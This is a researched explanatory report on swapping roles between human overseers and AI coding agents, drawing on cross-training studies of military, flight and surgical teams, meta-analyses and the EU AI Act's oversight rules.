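# Swapping roles between human overseers and AI systems

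## What role swapping is and what it is meant to fix

Role swapping is a way to train and check the people who oversee AI systems. The person who normally reviews an AI's work does the AI's task for a time, or the AI takes the reviewer's place and critiques human work or decisions, or both happen. The idea comes from cross-training, in which members of a human team learn each other's jobs.

A software company might have twelve engineers review the code changes that an AI agent writes. An agent is a language model that can open files, run programs and work through a task in many steps without a person prompting each one. Suppose the agent gets a bug report that customers who pay just after midnight receive invoices with the wrong date. It edits two files, adds a test and submits the change. An engineer reads the change and accepts it, rejects it with a comment, or corrects it herself. A person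 who reviews an AI's work in this way is called an overseer, and ordinarily this is the engineer's only role in the change.

In one half of a swap, the human overseer takes the bug report before the agent does and writes the change herself. She finds that the date logic is in two places and that the refund code depends on one of them. She also learns that a test set at noon is easy to write but wouldn't show whether the bug is fixed, while the midnight test she needs is fiddly. Then she opens the agent's version and compares it with hers.

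The other half makes the agent the reviewer. It can critique a change that an engineer wrote, or it can critique an engineer's verdict on a change. For example, after the engineer approves the invoice change, the agent might comment that the new test never runs at midnight. Critiquing a verdict is closer to a real exchange of positions, because the agent has to judge what a good reviewer should have noticed as well as whether the code works.

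A swap changes who does the work but not who has authority, so an engineer still decides whether the code goes in. Most researchers on human-AI teams also want a person in charge, according to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report written with military teams in mind. The reasons are partly ethical, since people carry the legal and moral responsibility, and partly practical, since people work better when they stay engaged.

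The case for swapping rests on three hoped-for results:

- Mutual prediction: the overseer foresees what the agent will do, and the agent what the overseer will judge.
- Error catching: the overseer finds wrong changes without rejecting too many right ones.
- Calibrated trust: the overseer relies on the agent where it is reliable and checks it where it is not.

An overseer can predict an agent's behavior well and still miss its errors. An engineer might know the agent's habits well enough to predict its variable names, for example, but not catch the refund bug. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the full two-way swap in AI oversight, so the available evidence is partial. Some comes from military, surgical and human-robot teams that swapped jobs, and some from studies of AI oversight that are relevant to one half of the exchange.

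### The vocabulary of cross-training

The National Academies define cross-training, following a 1996 paper by Volpe and colleagues, as a strategy that trains each team member in the duties of his or her teammates. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) lists three degrees of it. In positional clarification, team members are told about another job. In positional modelling, they watch someone do it, and in positional rotation, they do it themselves.

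For the twelve engineers, clarification could be an hour's talk on how the agent receives its tasks, which files it can open and which tests it runs. Modelling would mean following the agent's log from the bug report to the finished change, and rotation would mean writing the change themselves. Ordinary code review falls short even of modelling, because a reviewer sees the finished change but little of how the agent produced it.

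Nikolaidis and Shah, both roboticists at MIT, cite earlier findings that rotation has the strongest link to better team performance, because it gives people hands-on knowledge of a teammate's role. Rotation also takes more time than an hour-long talk, and it occupies an engineer who could have been reviewing. Experiments on human teams have produced conflicting results about how deep the training has to go.

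Cross-training is supposed to first build interpositional knowledge, which is what one team member knows about another member's job. Researchers can measure it with a quiz in which each member answers questions about the other members' roles. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, calls this measure inter-positional accuracy. An engineer might have to say whether the agent runs the whole test suite or only the tests near its edit, and what it does when a bug report is ambiguous. The psychologist Nancy Cooke and colleagues found that members of human teams often become more accurate about one another's roles over time, and that this gain correlates with better performance. The gain may not cause the better performance, since teams that practise together would probably improve on both measures anyway.

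The larger aim is a shared mental model. A mental model is a person's working picture of some part of the world, used to explain and predict it. Team members share one when they hold similar beliefs about who will do what, when and why. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides shared mental models into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. In the example, the task model includes what counts as a correct invoice date. The team model includes whether the agent will change the refund code without being asked, and whether this particular reviewer will insist on a midnight test. The theory is that people with similar models can predict one another, so they can coordinate with less talk and fewer conflicts.

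That theory fits oversight a little less well. Nikolaidis and Shah cite research in which human teams with similar mental models did better than teams whose models were more accurate but less alike. That is plausible when teammates mainly need to stay out of each other's way, but it is much less reassuring when one of them is reviewing the other's work. If the engineer and the agent both wrongly believe that the refund code ignores the invoice date, neither will catch the bug before it ships. Cooke and colleagues described the general problem in 2000: "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong."

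A second reason to prefer accuracy is that much of an AI system's behaviour is fixed, as *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out, so the human has to adopt the correct set of expectations. Two colleagues can adjust to each other, but an engineer mostly has to find out what the agent does. A sensible target for the twelve engineers is therefore to hold accurate beliefs about the agent while staying independent enough to disagree with it about a given change.

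The concept also has less support in AI oversight than in human teams. The same review found that, as of 2022, no version of a human-AI shared mental model had been quantitatively linked to better team performance, and no study had taken measurements from both the human and AI members of a team.

### What goes wrong when a person only watches

A person who only watches may lose attention, skill and a sense of how the work goes wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by doing the work, which the AI now does instead. An engineer who has approved several hundred changes since spring and written none is still formally a reviewer, but she might no longer spot the noon test.

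Poor understanding between people and AI hurts performance even when people's skills are fresh. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues reviewed research on teams that include an AI. They report that these teams often underperform, which they attribute to poor team cognition and inadequate mutual understanding. They also report that people overestimate the AI at first, and that their trust then tends to fall. An overseer who follows this pattern is likely to check too little early on and may later check too much.

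The National Academies committee judged that a human-AI team will not outperform a person or an AI working alone unless people can understand and predict the AI, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. The hoped-for results of swapping roles match the first three conditions fairly well, but swapping does nothing for timely control, which depends on tools and workload. If the company allows four minutes per change, even an engineer who understands the agent very well will still approve changes without checking them properly.

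### The legal duty on overseers in the EU

In the European Union, part of this is becoming a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official consolidated text, a high-risk system must reach its users in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

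- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between deployers and providers, the companies that supply the systems. The duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on providers. This matters for role swapping because a provider can put a warning in the manual, but only the employer can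 assign an engineer to write the invoice change.

Neither article requires role swapping, or any practice at the AI's task. Good documentation and a training course might be enough to satisfy their wording. Swapping is one possible way to meet the duty, but showing that it works better than a course would take evidence from outside the law.

The duty does not apply yet. High-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records that an amending law took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products under Annex I.

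These rules may well not apply to the twelve engineers. Annex III covers specified uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that not every AI system in those sectors counts as high-risk. An agent that repairs invoice dates probably doesn't. But because employment is on the list, a company that began to rate its engineers by the agent's critiques of their verdicts would need to reconsider whether the rules apply.

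### From human teams to human-AI teams

The most direct official call for work on this comes from the National Academies. Their committee found a great deal of knowledge about training human teams but no resources devoted explicitly to human-AI teams. It recommended that researchers adapt three established methods for human-AI teams: cross-training, procedural training (which drills a standard way of working) and perturbation training (which disrupts the usual way of working so that the team must adapt). It also recommended testing whether each method is feasible with an AI on the team and how it affects performance, communication, coordination and shared awareness of the situation.

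The committee recommended research on cross-training but did not tell employers to adopt it, and it warned that many team-training strategies might fit badly with the logistics of human-AI teams. In 2022 it saw AI's weak grasp of natural language as an obstacle to training together, and it advised concentrating on the task until AI could handle basic ideas about teamwork. Coding agents now read bug reports and write review comments in ordinary prose, so the agent's half of the swap has become practical.

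Some researchers, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, object to describing AI as a teammate. Shneiderman argues that the term misleads users about what AI can deliver, and he prefers terms like "supertools", which make clear that the person is in control. On that view, cross-training with an agent seems to make little sense. The National Academies committee kept the team metaphor. It replied that armed forces have long worked with animals, that interdependence is what makes a team, and that calling something a teammate does not give it equal authority. Under either view, an engineer can learn from doing a tool's job by hand, and the value of having the agent take the human's role depends on whether its critiques are worth reading.

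When two people swap jobs, both come back having learned something, but an AI agent may not. After the invoice exercise, the engineer remembers the refund code, but the agent that critiqued her verdict may take nothing into its next task, because a working session does not ordinarily alter the underlying model. To retain the lesson, the agent needs a file of project instructions that it reads at the start of each task, a store of notes, or further training by the developer. The robot in Nikolaidis and Shah's experiment could learn from its partner only because they had designed it to update its policy after each round of swapping. If the company gives the agent no way to retain what it learns, only the human can get better at predicting the other.

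The supplier may also replace the agent with a new version, and some of what the engineers learned will then be out of date. An AI may also do the task differently from a person. The committee compares this to disaster response, where nobody should assume that a dog or a drone searches rubble as a person would, or by the same cues. An engineer who writes the invoice change by hand learns where the job is hard for an engineer, but the agent may go wrong somewhere else.

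## What military and flight teams gained and lost by swapping

The oldest evidence on role swapping comes from teams of people, many of them students flying simulated aircraft or watching simulated radar screens. Human teams are a favourable case for swapping because a navigator who spends an hour at the pilot's controls remembers it afterwards and probably finds the same parts of the job hard as the pilot does. An AI agent may do neither. Any benefit found in human teams would therefore still have to be tested with an AI, while a weak result would give employers less reason to expect much from swaps between an engineer and an agent.

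### The early experiments

Volpe and colleagues, whose 1996 paper is the source of the National Academies' definition of cross-training, tested it on 80 male undergraduates who worked in pairs on a simulated flight task. They cross-trained some of the pairs, and within both groups they gave some pairs a heavy workload and others a light one. The cross-trained pairs showed better teamwork, communicated better and scored higher. Volpe and colleagues had predicted that the training would matter more under a heavy workload, but the results did not support this.

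Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998), in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, repeated and extended the work with 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task. They compared teams with and without cross-training, again under different workloads. The cross-trained teams learned more about one another's jobs, and rotation was effective for highly interdependent work. This time, cross-training made an important difference only when the workload was high.

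Cross-training probably helps because it reduces the need to talk. A team member who doesn't know what a teammate needs can ask on a quiet day, but on a busy day neither has time for the question. A member who has worked in the teammate's role can send the right information without being asked. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues call this implicit coordination, and they suggest that cross-training may work by making it possible.

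The account is sensible, but it doesn't fully apply to someone who reviews an agent's code. An engineer with forty changes in her queue has a high workload, but her problem is too little time to read. The agent isn't waiting for her to pass it a bearing or a fuel reading, and she isn't losing time by asking it questions. Knowing the agent's job might help her read faster or look in better places, but the radar teams seem to have benefited in a different way.

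The workload finding is also less secure than it looks, since the 1996 experiment tested for the same pattern and did not find it. A later helicopter experiment found no sign that cross-training mattered more in a complex environment than in a simple one. The results don't flatly contradict one another, because complexity is not the same as workload and the tasks differed. Still, the radar team results alone don't make having very busy reviewers a strong argument for swapping roles.

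### How knowing another job might improve results

Cross-training might help teams only because they feel they have received more attention. Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, therefore examined how the training affects a team's score. They ran two experiments using computer simulations, one with 45 teams and one with 49, and compared different levels of cross-training.

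The two experiments largely agreed. Cross-training gave team members a better shared understanding of how they were supposed to work together. Teams with a better shared understanding tended to perform better, and their better coordination accounted for the link, a pattern statisticians call mediation. Mediation doesn't prove that one step caused the next, because experimenters can choose which teams get the training but not which teams coordinate well. A team of unusually able students might have understood the task clearly, coordinated smoothly and scored highly simply because of their ability.

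If swapping roles helps by improving coordination, the gain in an oversight job may come before the review starts. Suppose an engineer has fixed the invoice bug by hand and knows that the refund code depends on the same date logic. The next time she files a similar report for the agent, she can mention that dependency, which gives the agent a better chance of getting the change right. An employer who measured only how many errors she caught in review would miss this benefit.

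*The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance* (Sabella, 2000), a doctoral dissertation, gives more detail on what is probably the first of the two experiments, so the two reports should not count as separate evidence. Sabella placed 135 psychology undergraduates in 45 three-person teams, assigned their roles at random, and had them fly helicopter missions on a desktop simulator. Sabella studied only clarification (hearing about another job) and modelling (watching it done), not rotation.

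Cross-training made the students' mental models more accurate and more alike, but only accuracy predicted how well a team coordinated. The research that Nikolaidis and Shah cite favoured similarity, so this result is more encouraging for anyone who oversees an AI.

Sabella's dissertation also measured backup behaviour, which means stepping in to help or cover for a teammate. Teams that did more of it, and did it better, scored higher. But neither the accuracy nor the similarity of their mental models predicted how much of it they did or how well. Of everything these experiments measured, backup behaviour is probably the closest to what a code reviewer does when she notices that the test for a bug that occurs at midnight is set at noon. So the helicopter teams offer some support for the idea that understanding another job improves handoffs, but none for the idea that it leads people to step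 in when a teammate is making a mistake.

With 45 teams, a correlation has to reach about .3 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so Sabella could have missed a modest link. Still, the argument that swapping helps catch errors has to rest on other evidence.

### Whether a talk can replace a turn at the job

Rotation takes a lot of resources, and several researchers have tried to get the same effect with fewer. In *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and Kiekel (2000) designed a shorter "conceptual" form of cross-training that concentrated on knowledge of teamwork, and compared it with full cross-training and two control conditions. Three-person teams flew two simulated helicopter missions, and the researchers measured their performance, how they worked together, how well they kept track of the situation, and their knowledge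 of teamwork and of one another's tasks.

Teams that received full cross-training gained more of both kinds of knowledge than teams in any other condition. But Cooke and colleagues found only weak support for the full version improving performance, and minimal support for the short version doing so. Teams that knew more did tend to perform better, but as with coordination, the correlation could be partly due to abler teams both learning more and performing better.

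The short course didn't give people as much knowledge as the long one, so a talk is not a substitute for doing the job. The long course didn't improve performance much more than the short one did, though. If a manager had the twelve engineers each spend a day writing changes by hand, a quiz afterwards would probably show that they had learned a good deal about the agent's task, but it wouldn't show whether they reviewed any better.

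Other experiments don't settle how deep the training must go. Sabella's students improved their mental models without ever doing one another's jobs, so he recommended both clarification and modelling for training teams. Marks and colleagues got inconsistent results about depth from their two experiments. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues suggest that the right depth depends on the task, and their evidence for rotation comes from highly interdependent work. This would explain some of the disagreement, though nobody seems to have worked out how interdependent a task must be before watching is no longer enough.

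Training teams in how to interact and having leaders brief them is a less demanding alternative to swapping roles. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) formed 237 undergraduates into 79 three-member tank platoons on a simple simulator. They varied whether the teams had interaction training, what briefing their leader gave them, and whether the conditions they then met were routine or new. Both the training and the briefings affected the teams' mental models, which in turn improved communication and performance. Mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly when conditions were new.

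A company could copy this in an afternoon by having the engineer who knows the agent best brief the other eleven on where it tends to go wrong, which files it misses, and what she now checks first. Rotation ought to be shown to beat a good briefing before a company adopts it, but most of the favourable experiments compared cross-training with no cross-training. The tank result also suggests that either kind of preparation would be most useful when the agent gets a kind of task it hasn't had before. Preparation is probably least useful for routine changes.

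### When the hours come out of a fixed budget

People who spend time in someone else's role have less time for their own. An experiment published in 2000 shows the harm this can do. Teams made decisions under time pressure in a simulated naval surveillance task. Each team had three training sessions, then three timed exercise sessions.

The experimenters divided the teams into three groups. In the cross-trained group, each member spent one whole training session at each of the team's three positions. The other two groups had no cross-training. At the first exercise session, the experimenters moved every member of the cross-trained group and one of the other groups to a different position without warning. The third group was a control whose members kept their positions.

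The control teams, which had not cross-trained, improved faster during training and performed better during the exercises than the cross-trained teams. But the surprise move significantly damaged only the control teams' performance.

Differences in practice may explain much of this. By the first exercise, control members had spent three sessions on the job they were about to do, cross-trained members had spent one, and members who had moved without cross-training had spent none. One session would be better than none and worse than three even if shared mental models played no part. The experimenters had expected cross-training to help by giving teams a better shared understanding of how they interacted, but any such benefit was too small to make up for the lost practice.

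The experiment had no group that cross-trained and then stayed put, so the shortfall against the control teams combines the effects of less practice and a surprise move. The move did not significantly harm the cross-trained teams, so less practice is the likelier cause. A fourth group would have made this much clearer. It would also have shown how much swapping reduces performance on ordinary days when nobody has to move, which is what an employer most wants to know.

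With three positions and equal turns, each member of these teams gave up two-thirds of the practice on any one job, which is more than anyone would ask of a working reviewer. If writing the invoice change by hand takes an engineer two hours and a review takes four minutes, she gives up thirty reviews to write it. That might be tolerable once a month, but it would be absurd to do it every day.

The naval teams improved during training, so they were also still learning, and people who are still learning lose the most from missing practice. An engineer who has reviewed code for six years will hardly get worse at it by missing thirty reviews. She may also gain less from swapping, because she has probably written a lot of code and knows most of what a turn at writing it would teach a beginner. Engineers who joined after the agent did, and who have never written a change like this one, may gain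 the most, but they also most need the review practice they would miss.

Suppose cross-training lowers performance by *c* in an ordinary session and prevents a loss of *g* in a session where someone has to take over another job. If a fraction *p* of sessions involve a takeover, cross-training is worthwhile when *p* × *g* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently when *p* is larger than *c* / (*c* + *g*). To use invented numbers, if cross-training lowered performance by two points in an ordinary session and saved eighteen in a takeover, it would be worthwhile as long as more than one session in ten involved a takeover. A company would have to find its own numbers. The same training could therefore be worthwhile for a warship, where people get hurt or fall ill at their posts, but not for an office where nobody ever takes over another job.

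### Disrupting the routine instead

Teams can also prepare for surprises by practising with disruptions. In perturbation training, for example, a trainer might cut the communication link between two members, who then have to pass their messages through a third. Everyone stays in their own job, so nobody loses practice at it.

*Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared this method with cross-training and procedural training. The researchers divided 26 teams among the three methods and had each team fly nine missions with a simulated drone. Three of the missions were critical tests of how well the team adapted to a new situation. The researchers measured performance, how quickly the teams responded to the new events, and how much knowledge they shared.

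The teams with perturbation training significantly outperformed the others on two of the three critical missions, and the cross-trained teams had the highest average on the third. Cross-training also significantly increased members' knowledge of teamwork. The teams with procedural training adapted least well.

Gorman and colleagues explain the result by saying that teams that have had to vary their coordination in training are better prepared for work that requires them to vary it again. Cross-training teaches people useful facts about one another's jobs, but it doesn't make them practise changing how they work together.

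The same idea could also explain the result of the naval experiment. The cross-trained teams had changed seats between sessions throughout their training, so they were used to moving when the experimenters moved them at the start of the exercises. Practice at moving may have protected them, as well as practice at the other jobs. The experiment didn't separate the two effects. If the moving itself mattered, an employer could get some of the protection by changing who works with whom, which is much easier than having everyone learn everyone's job.

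*Team coordination dynamics*, a study of drone teams, gives that suggestion some support. It compared intact teams with mixed ones, whose members had no long history of working together, and introduced "roadblocks", which were new and unexpected changes in the task. The mixed teams were more adaptive and coordinated more stably, and teams with more stable coordination tended to overcome more roadblocks. Adjusting to a new partner may itself be a form of perturbation training.

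*Outcomes of Shared Mental Models of Team Members in Cross Training*, a study of naval cadets, points the other way. It compared 12 newly formed teams with 11 seasoned ones, and the seasoned teams did better. According to *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying*, a review of research on teams under stress outside medicine, the seasoned teams were also better at noticing changes in their teammates. The researchers randomly assigned cadets to the new teams but used existing seasoned teams, so the two groups may have differed in more than familiarity. Because both groups had cross-training, the comparison does not measure its effect on either.

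There are reasons for caution about the drone experiment too. It had twenty-six teams across three training methods, or eight or nine per method, so one or two very good teams could have moved an average a long way. The researchers were also testing a method they presented as new against established ones. The experiment suggests that perturbation training is a serious competitor to cross-training where the aim is adaptability, but one small experiment has not shown that it is better in general.

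Perturbation training may suit AI oversight well. The National Academies committee argued that teams should train with both accurate and inaccurate AI so they can carry on when the system fails, and it named perturbation training as a possible way to do this. The committee noted that roboticists had already tried it with human-robot teams. For the twelve engineers, it might mean hiding the agent's test results for a morning so the reviewers have to decide for themselves which tests matter. This would slow the reviews but wouldn't take anyone away from reviewing.

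Disruption also has drawbacks. The committee notes that organisations often use procedural training for stressful jobs with a high workload, where departing from the standard way of working can have serious consequences. For example, an exercise that rewards improvisation could lead someone to improvise a rollback of the payment system when they should follow the standard procedure. The committee considers it an open research question when to train for variety and when to train for a standard.

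### What the meta-analyses found

The most awkward result for anyone who proposes a swap comes from a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. Salas, Nichols and Driskell (2007), in *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams*, combined 28 effect sizes from seven studies. Overall, team training improved performance by a small to moderate amount. They then looked at which ingredients of the training went with the improvement:

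| Ingredient | What the team does | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination and adaptation training | Learns to change how it coordinates, and to manage with less communication | .61 |
| Guided self-correction | Reviews its own performance, with guidance, and decides what to change | .45 |
| Cross-training | Learns the duties of its other members | −.09 |

The coefficient *r* runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relation. A value of −.09 is close to zero, which indicates that cross-training contributed little or nothing, not that it did harm. The other two ingredients contributed a good deal. The result is surprising after the 1996 and 1998 experiments, both of which Eduardo Salas had worked on.

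However, seven studies is a small sample. They supplied an average of four effect sizes each, and results from the same study tend to be similar. As a rough guide, even with 28 independent results, a correlation of −.09 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −.45 to .29. With only seven, the interval would be about −.79 to .71, and the interval around .61 would also include zero. The actual uncertainty is somewhere between these two cases. So the ranking is a reason to doubt that cross-training is the best use of training time, but it can't rule out a useful effect.

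Comparing separate studies gives weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment, and adding more studies would not change that. Volpe and colleagues assigned students to cross-training at random, so when the cross-trained pairs did better, the training was the likely cause. In a comparison between studies, the amount of cross-training is not randomly assigned. The studies that used a lot of it may also have used harder tasks, stricter measures or less experienced teams, and seven studies are too few to separate these effects. A programme that spends most of its hours on cross-training also has fewer hours for anything else.

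The experiments and the meta-analysis can both be right. Volpe and Cannon-Bowers compared cross-training with no cross-training. Salas, Nichols and Driskell asked whether training with more cross-training in it did better than training with more of something else. Cross-training could easily work better than no cross-training and still work less well than a course that teaches coordination directly. An employer with a fixed number of training hours has to choose between kinds of training, so it should give the meta-analysis more weight.

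The aims of the methods also overlap more than the table suggests. Coordination and adaptation training is meant to reduce how much a team needs to talk, and Cannon-Bowers and colleagues think cross-training may do the same by letting people anticipate one another. If less talk is the goal, teaching it directly takes fewer steps than cross-training, which first teaches people about other jobs. The helicopter experiments suggest that this knowledge doesn't fully translate into better performance.

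*The Effects of Team Training on Team Outcomes* (Delise, Gorman and colleagues, 2010), a later meta-analysis, found stronger support for team training in general. It combined 21 studies from 1986 to 2007, with teams from laboratories, hospitals, silver mines and the armed forces. Earlier reviews, which assessed studies without combining their numbers, had found only weak support. In the meta-analysis, team training was associated with better results overall and in each of five categories: attitudes, knowledge, teamwork skill, task skill as rated by people, and task skill as measured by objective counts. This is good evidence for training teams, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a swap and some other method.

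They kept ratings and objective counts apart because earlier research had found an average correlation of only .39 between the two kinds of performance measure, which means that one accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in the other. People often enjoy cross-training, and the review of teams under stress describes a study in which it gave teams a more positive experience than another method did. So engineers may well come back from a week of writing changes and sincerely report that they now understand the agent much better, but that report would be weak evidence that they will catch more of its mistakes.

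Delise and colleagues also distinguish between what people can do straight after training and what they still do later on the job. Most of the evidence on cross-training is about the first. The naval teams, for example, trained and then did exercises within a single experiment. It is hard to tell from this whether an engineer who wrote the invoice change in spring will still think of the refund code in autumn. This difference matters more with an AI than between people, because the National Academies committee expects that training will need constant reassessment as the AI's abilities change.

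The committee viewed cross-training more favourably, judging its net effect positive, especially on shared understanding and on how team members interact. It based this judgement on Marks and colleagues, and its chapter on training does not discuss the 2007 ranking. However, it warned that no method of team training is universally accepted, because the setting and the people affect how well each one works.

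### When a swap is worth the practice time

The best reason to swap roles is a real chance that someone will have to take over. Cross-training made the naval teams worse at ordinary work, but it made up for at least part of that loss when the experimenters moved them. A person overseeing an AI agent is in a similar position if she has to finish the job herself when the agent fails. Suppose the supplier withdraws the agent on the last day of the month, and the invoices still have to go out. An engineer who has recently written such a change will cope better than one who has only approved them. If the company would just wait for the agent to come back, this reason doesn't apply.

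Rotation worked for the radar teams on highly interdependent tasks, where each member's work depends on what the others are doing at that moment. Reviewing a finished change is usually less interdependent, because the engineer reads it after the agent has done the work. It becomes more interdependent if she watches the agent work, answers its questions, and stops it when it opens the wrong file. Employers therefore have a better case for rotation when overseers supervise live than when they work through a queue of finished changes. For queue work, a briefing or a session spent following the agent's log may be enough.

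A high workload strengthens the case for cross-training only slightly. One experiment found that cross-training mattered only under high load, but another looked for that pattern and didn't find it. The naval teams worked under time pressure, and those that cross-trained still did worse than the control group. High load is probably a better reason to cross-train when it comes from having to keep up with other people or systems. If it comes from a long queue, shortening the queue is more likely to help.

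The last condition is spare time, which may well be the hardest to meet. High load rarely leaves time for training, so the teams that might benefit most under pressure are often the least able to practise. Teams can train in a quiet period for a busy one, as armed forces do. They can also use simulation, which the National Academies committee recommends partly because it lets trainees experience events that are rare in real work. For example, an engineer could spend a slow afternoon fixing last year's midnight bug in a copy of the code, with no customer waiting. But a company that gives its reviewers four minutes per change all year round would have to hire more reviewers or accept slower reviews before it could start training.

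## What surgical and medical teams gained when staff swapped jobs

Medical educators borrowed cross-training from US Navy research and tried it on working nurses, doctors and pharmacists as well as on students. Their studies are closer to an employer's situation than the flight simulator studies were, because most of the trainees had busy jobs to return to. A scrub nurse, who prepares instruments and hands them to the surgeon, is in a position a little like an overseer's. She watches someone else do the main task, has to anticipate what that person will need, and may notice a mistake. But unlike an engineer, who can refuse an agent's change, she can only object to what the surgeon does.

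### Nurses who learned to operate

At Rigshospitalet, the university hospital in Copenhagen, scrub nurses take the surgeon's place in simulated endovascular operations, in which the surgeon works inside the blood vessels with wires and catheters, guided by X-ray images. The hospital already ran simulator courses for trainee surgeons and opened them to nurses, according to *Improving EVAR Through Simulation Training* (Skov, Lawaetz and colleagues, 2024). (EVAR is endovascular aneurysm repair, in which the surgeon lines a weakened aorta with a stent graft.) Both nurses and surgeons asked why nurses should learn to operate. One answer was that some experienced nurses had never properly seen certain steps, because they stood with their backs to the procedure while preparing instruments.

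Lawaetz, Siercke and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation-based role-reversal training program improves knowledge, skills, and job satisfaction*, followed 11 nurses through a course on treating diseased leg and pelvic arteries. Each nurse had already assisted at about 100 such procedures. The nurses studied online, passed a multiple-choice test to finish each module, and worked through five simulated cases four times each. They planned the operation and chose the devices themselves. An instructor worked with one nurse at a time, giving feedback and moving the X-ray machine when the nurse asked.

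Before and after the course, each nurse treated the same simulated artery without any feedback. The median results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor's global rating (out of 55) | 19 | 43 |
| Instructor's checklist (out of 85) | 49 | 73 |
| Time to finish (minutes) | 39.2 | 18.4 |
| X-ray time (minutes) | 21.0 | 10.1 |
| Knowledge test (out of 20) | 12 | 14 |
| Contrast dye used (millilitres) | 69 | 55 |

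Every change except the last was statistically significant. There was no control group, and the instructor who taught the nurses also rated them, so the two ratings may overstate the course's benefits. But the times, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, fell by more than half. Some of that drop must come from familiarity with the simulator, but the study is still good evidence that people who practise a colleague's job learn to do a basic version of it.

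The knowledge score rose much less than the practical scores. These nurses had watched the operation many times, so they probably knew many of the facts already but lacked practice at making the decisions and handling the wires. A written quiz might likewise miss much of what an engineer learns from writing a change herself.

### Whether they did their own jobs better

The speed of a simulated operation measures performance in the surgeon's job, but these nurses were returning to nursing. *Promising effects of simulation-based education on stress-level and team performance* (2021), a conference abstract on training for aneurysm repair, reports figures from real operations. Eight nurse assistants who knew leg procedures but had no experience of aneurysm repair started the training, and seven finished. Observers recorded the operating team's errors before and after the training, and wireless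 monitors recorded the variation in each nurse's heartbeat, which tends to fall under stress.

Errors fell from an average of 7.3 an hour to 3.6. Most of the errors were technical, and about a fifth were failures of communication. Stress appeared lower in five of the seven nurses, but this is weak evidence that the training helped. If the training did nothing and each nurse's stress was equally likely to rise or fall, it would fall in five or more of them 23 per cent of the time.

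The halving of errors is more impressive, but there was no control group here either. Nurses new to an operation would probably improve with experience even without a simulator, and some operations are harder than others. A second group of beginners who assisted at the same number of operations without the course would have shown how much of the gain came from the training. Skov, Lawaetz and colleagues (2024) studied the same subject prospectively in *Role-reversal simulation training to enhance performance and reduce stress*. Lawaetz and colleagues summarize the earlier work on the aneurysm course as showing fewer errors and less stress.

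The benefit participants describe most often is being able to anticipate their colleagues. One or two months after the leg-artery course, nurses said they now knew which step came next and why the surgeon wanted a particular tool. One said the doctors could tell that her questions were better thought out. The researchers did not interview the surgeons, who could have confirmed or denied this.

Neurosurgical staff in Monza, Italy, reported something similar. In *Boosting teamwork between scrub nurses and neurosurgeons*, De Laurentis, Pirillo and colleagues (2024) had ten scrub nurses remove a tumour from a model brain while neurosurgeons passed them the instruments. Three to four weeks later, the nurses rated themselves significantly higher on anticipation than before (p = 0.009), and higher on exchanging information. Their ratings for managing tasks did not change significantly. This may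 be because the exercise gave them the surgeon's point of view but taught them little about organising their own work.

*Role swapping between nurses and physicians in simulated endoscopy training enhances collaboration* (Borrelli de Andreis, Vadalà di Prampero and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 10 endoscopists and 12 nurses. Each profession first taught the other its tasks. Each pair then swapped roles for about half an hour. The nurse steered a colonoscope through a silicone model while the endoscopist prepared the room, monitored the patient and managed the instruments. Two weeks later, nurses felt more confident about advancing the scope, and endoscopists felt more confident about diluting medicines and discharging patients. Both professions also rated their communication, teamwork and awareness of the situation higher.

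These reports agree, and it is plausible that someone who has done a job can better foresee its next step. But in each case the participants judged the training's effect on themselves, and nobody compared them with colleagues who hadn't taken it. None of the studies tested this foresight directly, although a test would be easy to design. An experimenter could pause a simulated operation, ask the nurse what the surgeon will want next, and check her answer.

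### Comparisons with staff who did not swap

Hedges, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Cross-Training on Medical Teams' Teamwork and Collaboration*, ran a randomised comparison with 24 residents (qualified staff in further training), working in pairs of one physician and one pharmacist. In half the pairs, the physician learned to calculate a drug dose and the pharmacist learned to put a breathing tube into a simulated patient. In the other half, each practised their own profession's task. All the pairs treated a simulated patient in their usual roles before and after the training. The study took each participant at most an hour.

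Participants rated their teamwork out of 54. The average rating rose from 42.8 to 46.1 in the swapped group and from 44.1 to 45.8 in the control group. Only the swapped group's rise was statistically significant, and Hedges and colleagues concluded that cross-training may improve teamwork.

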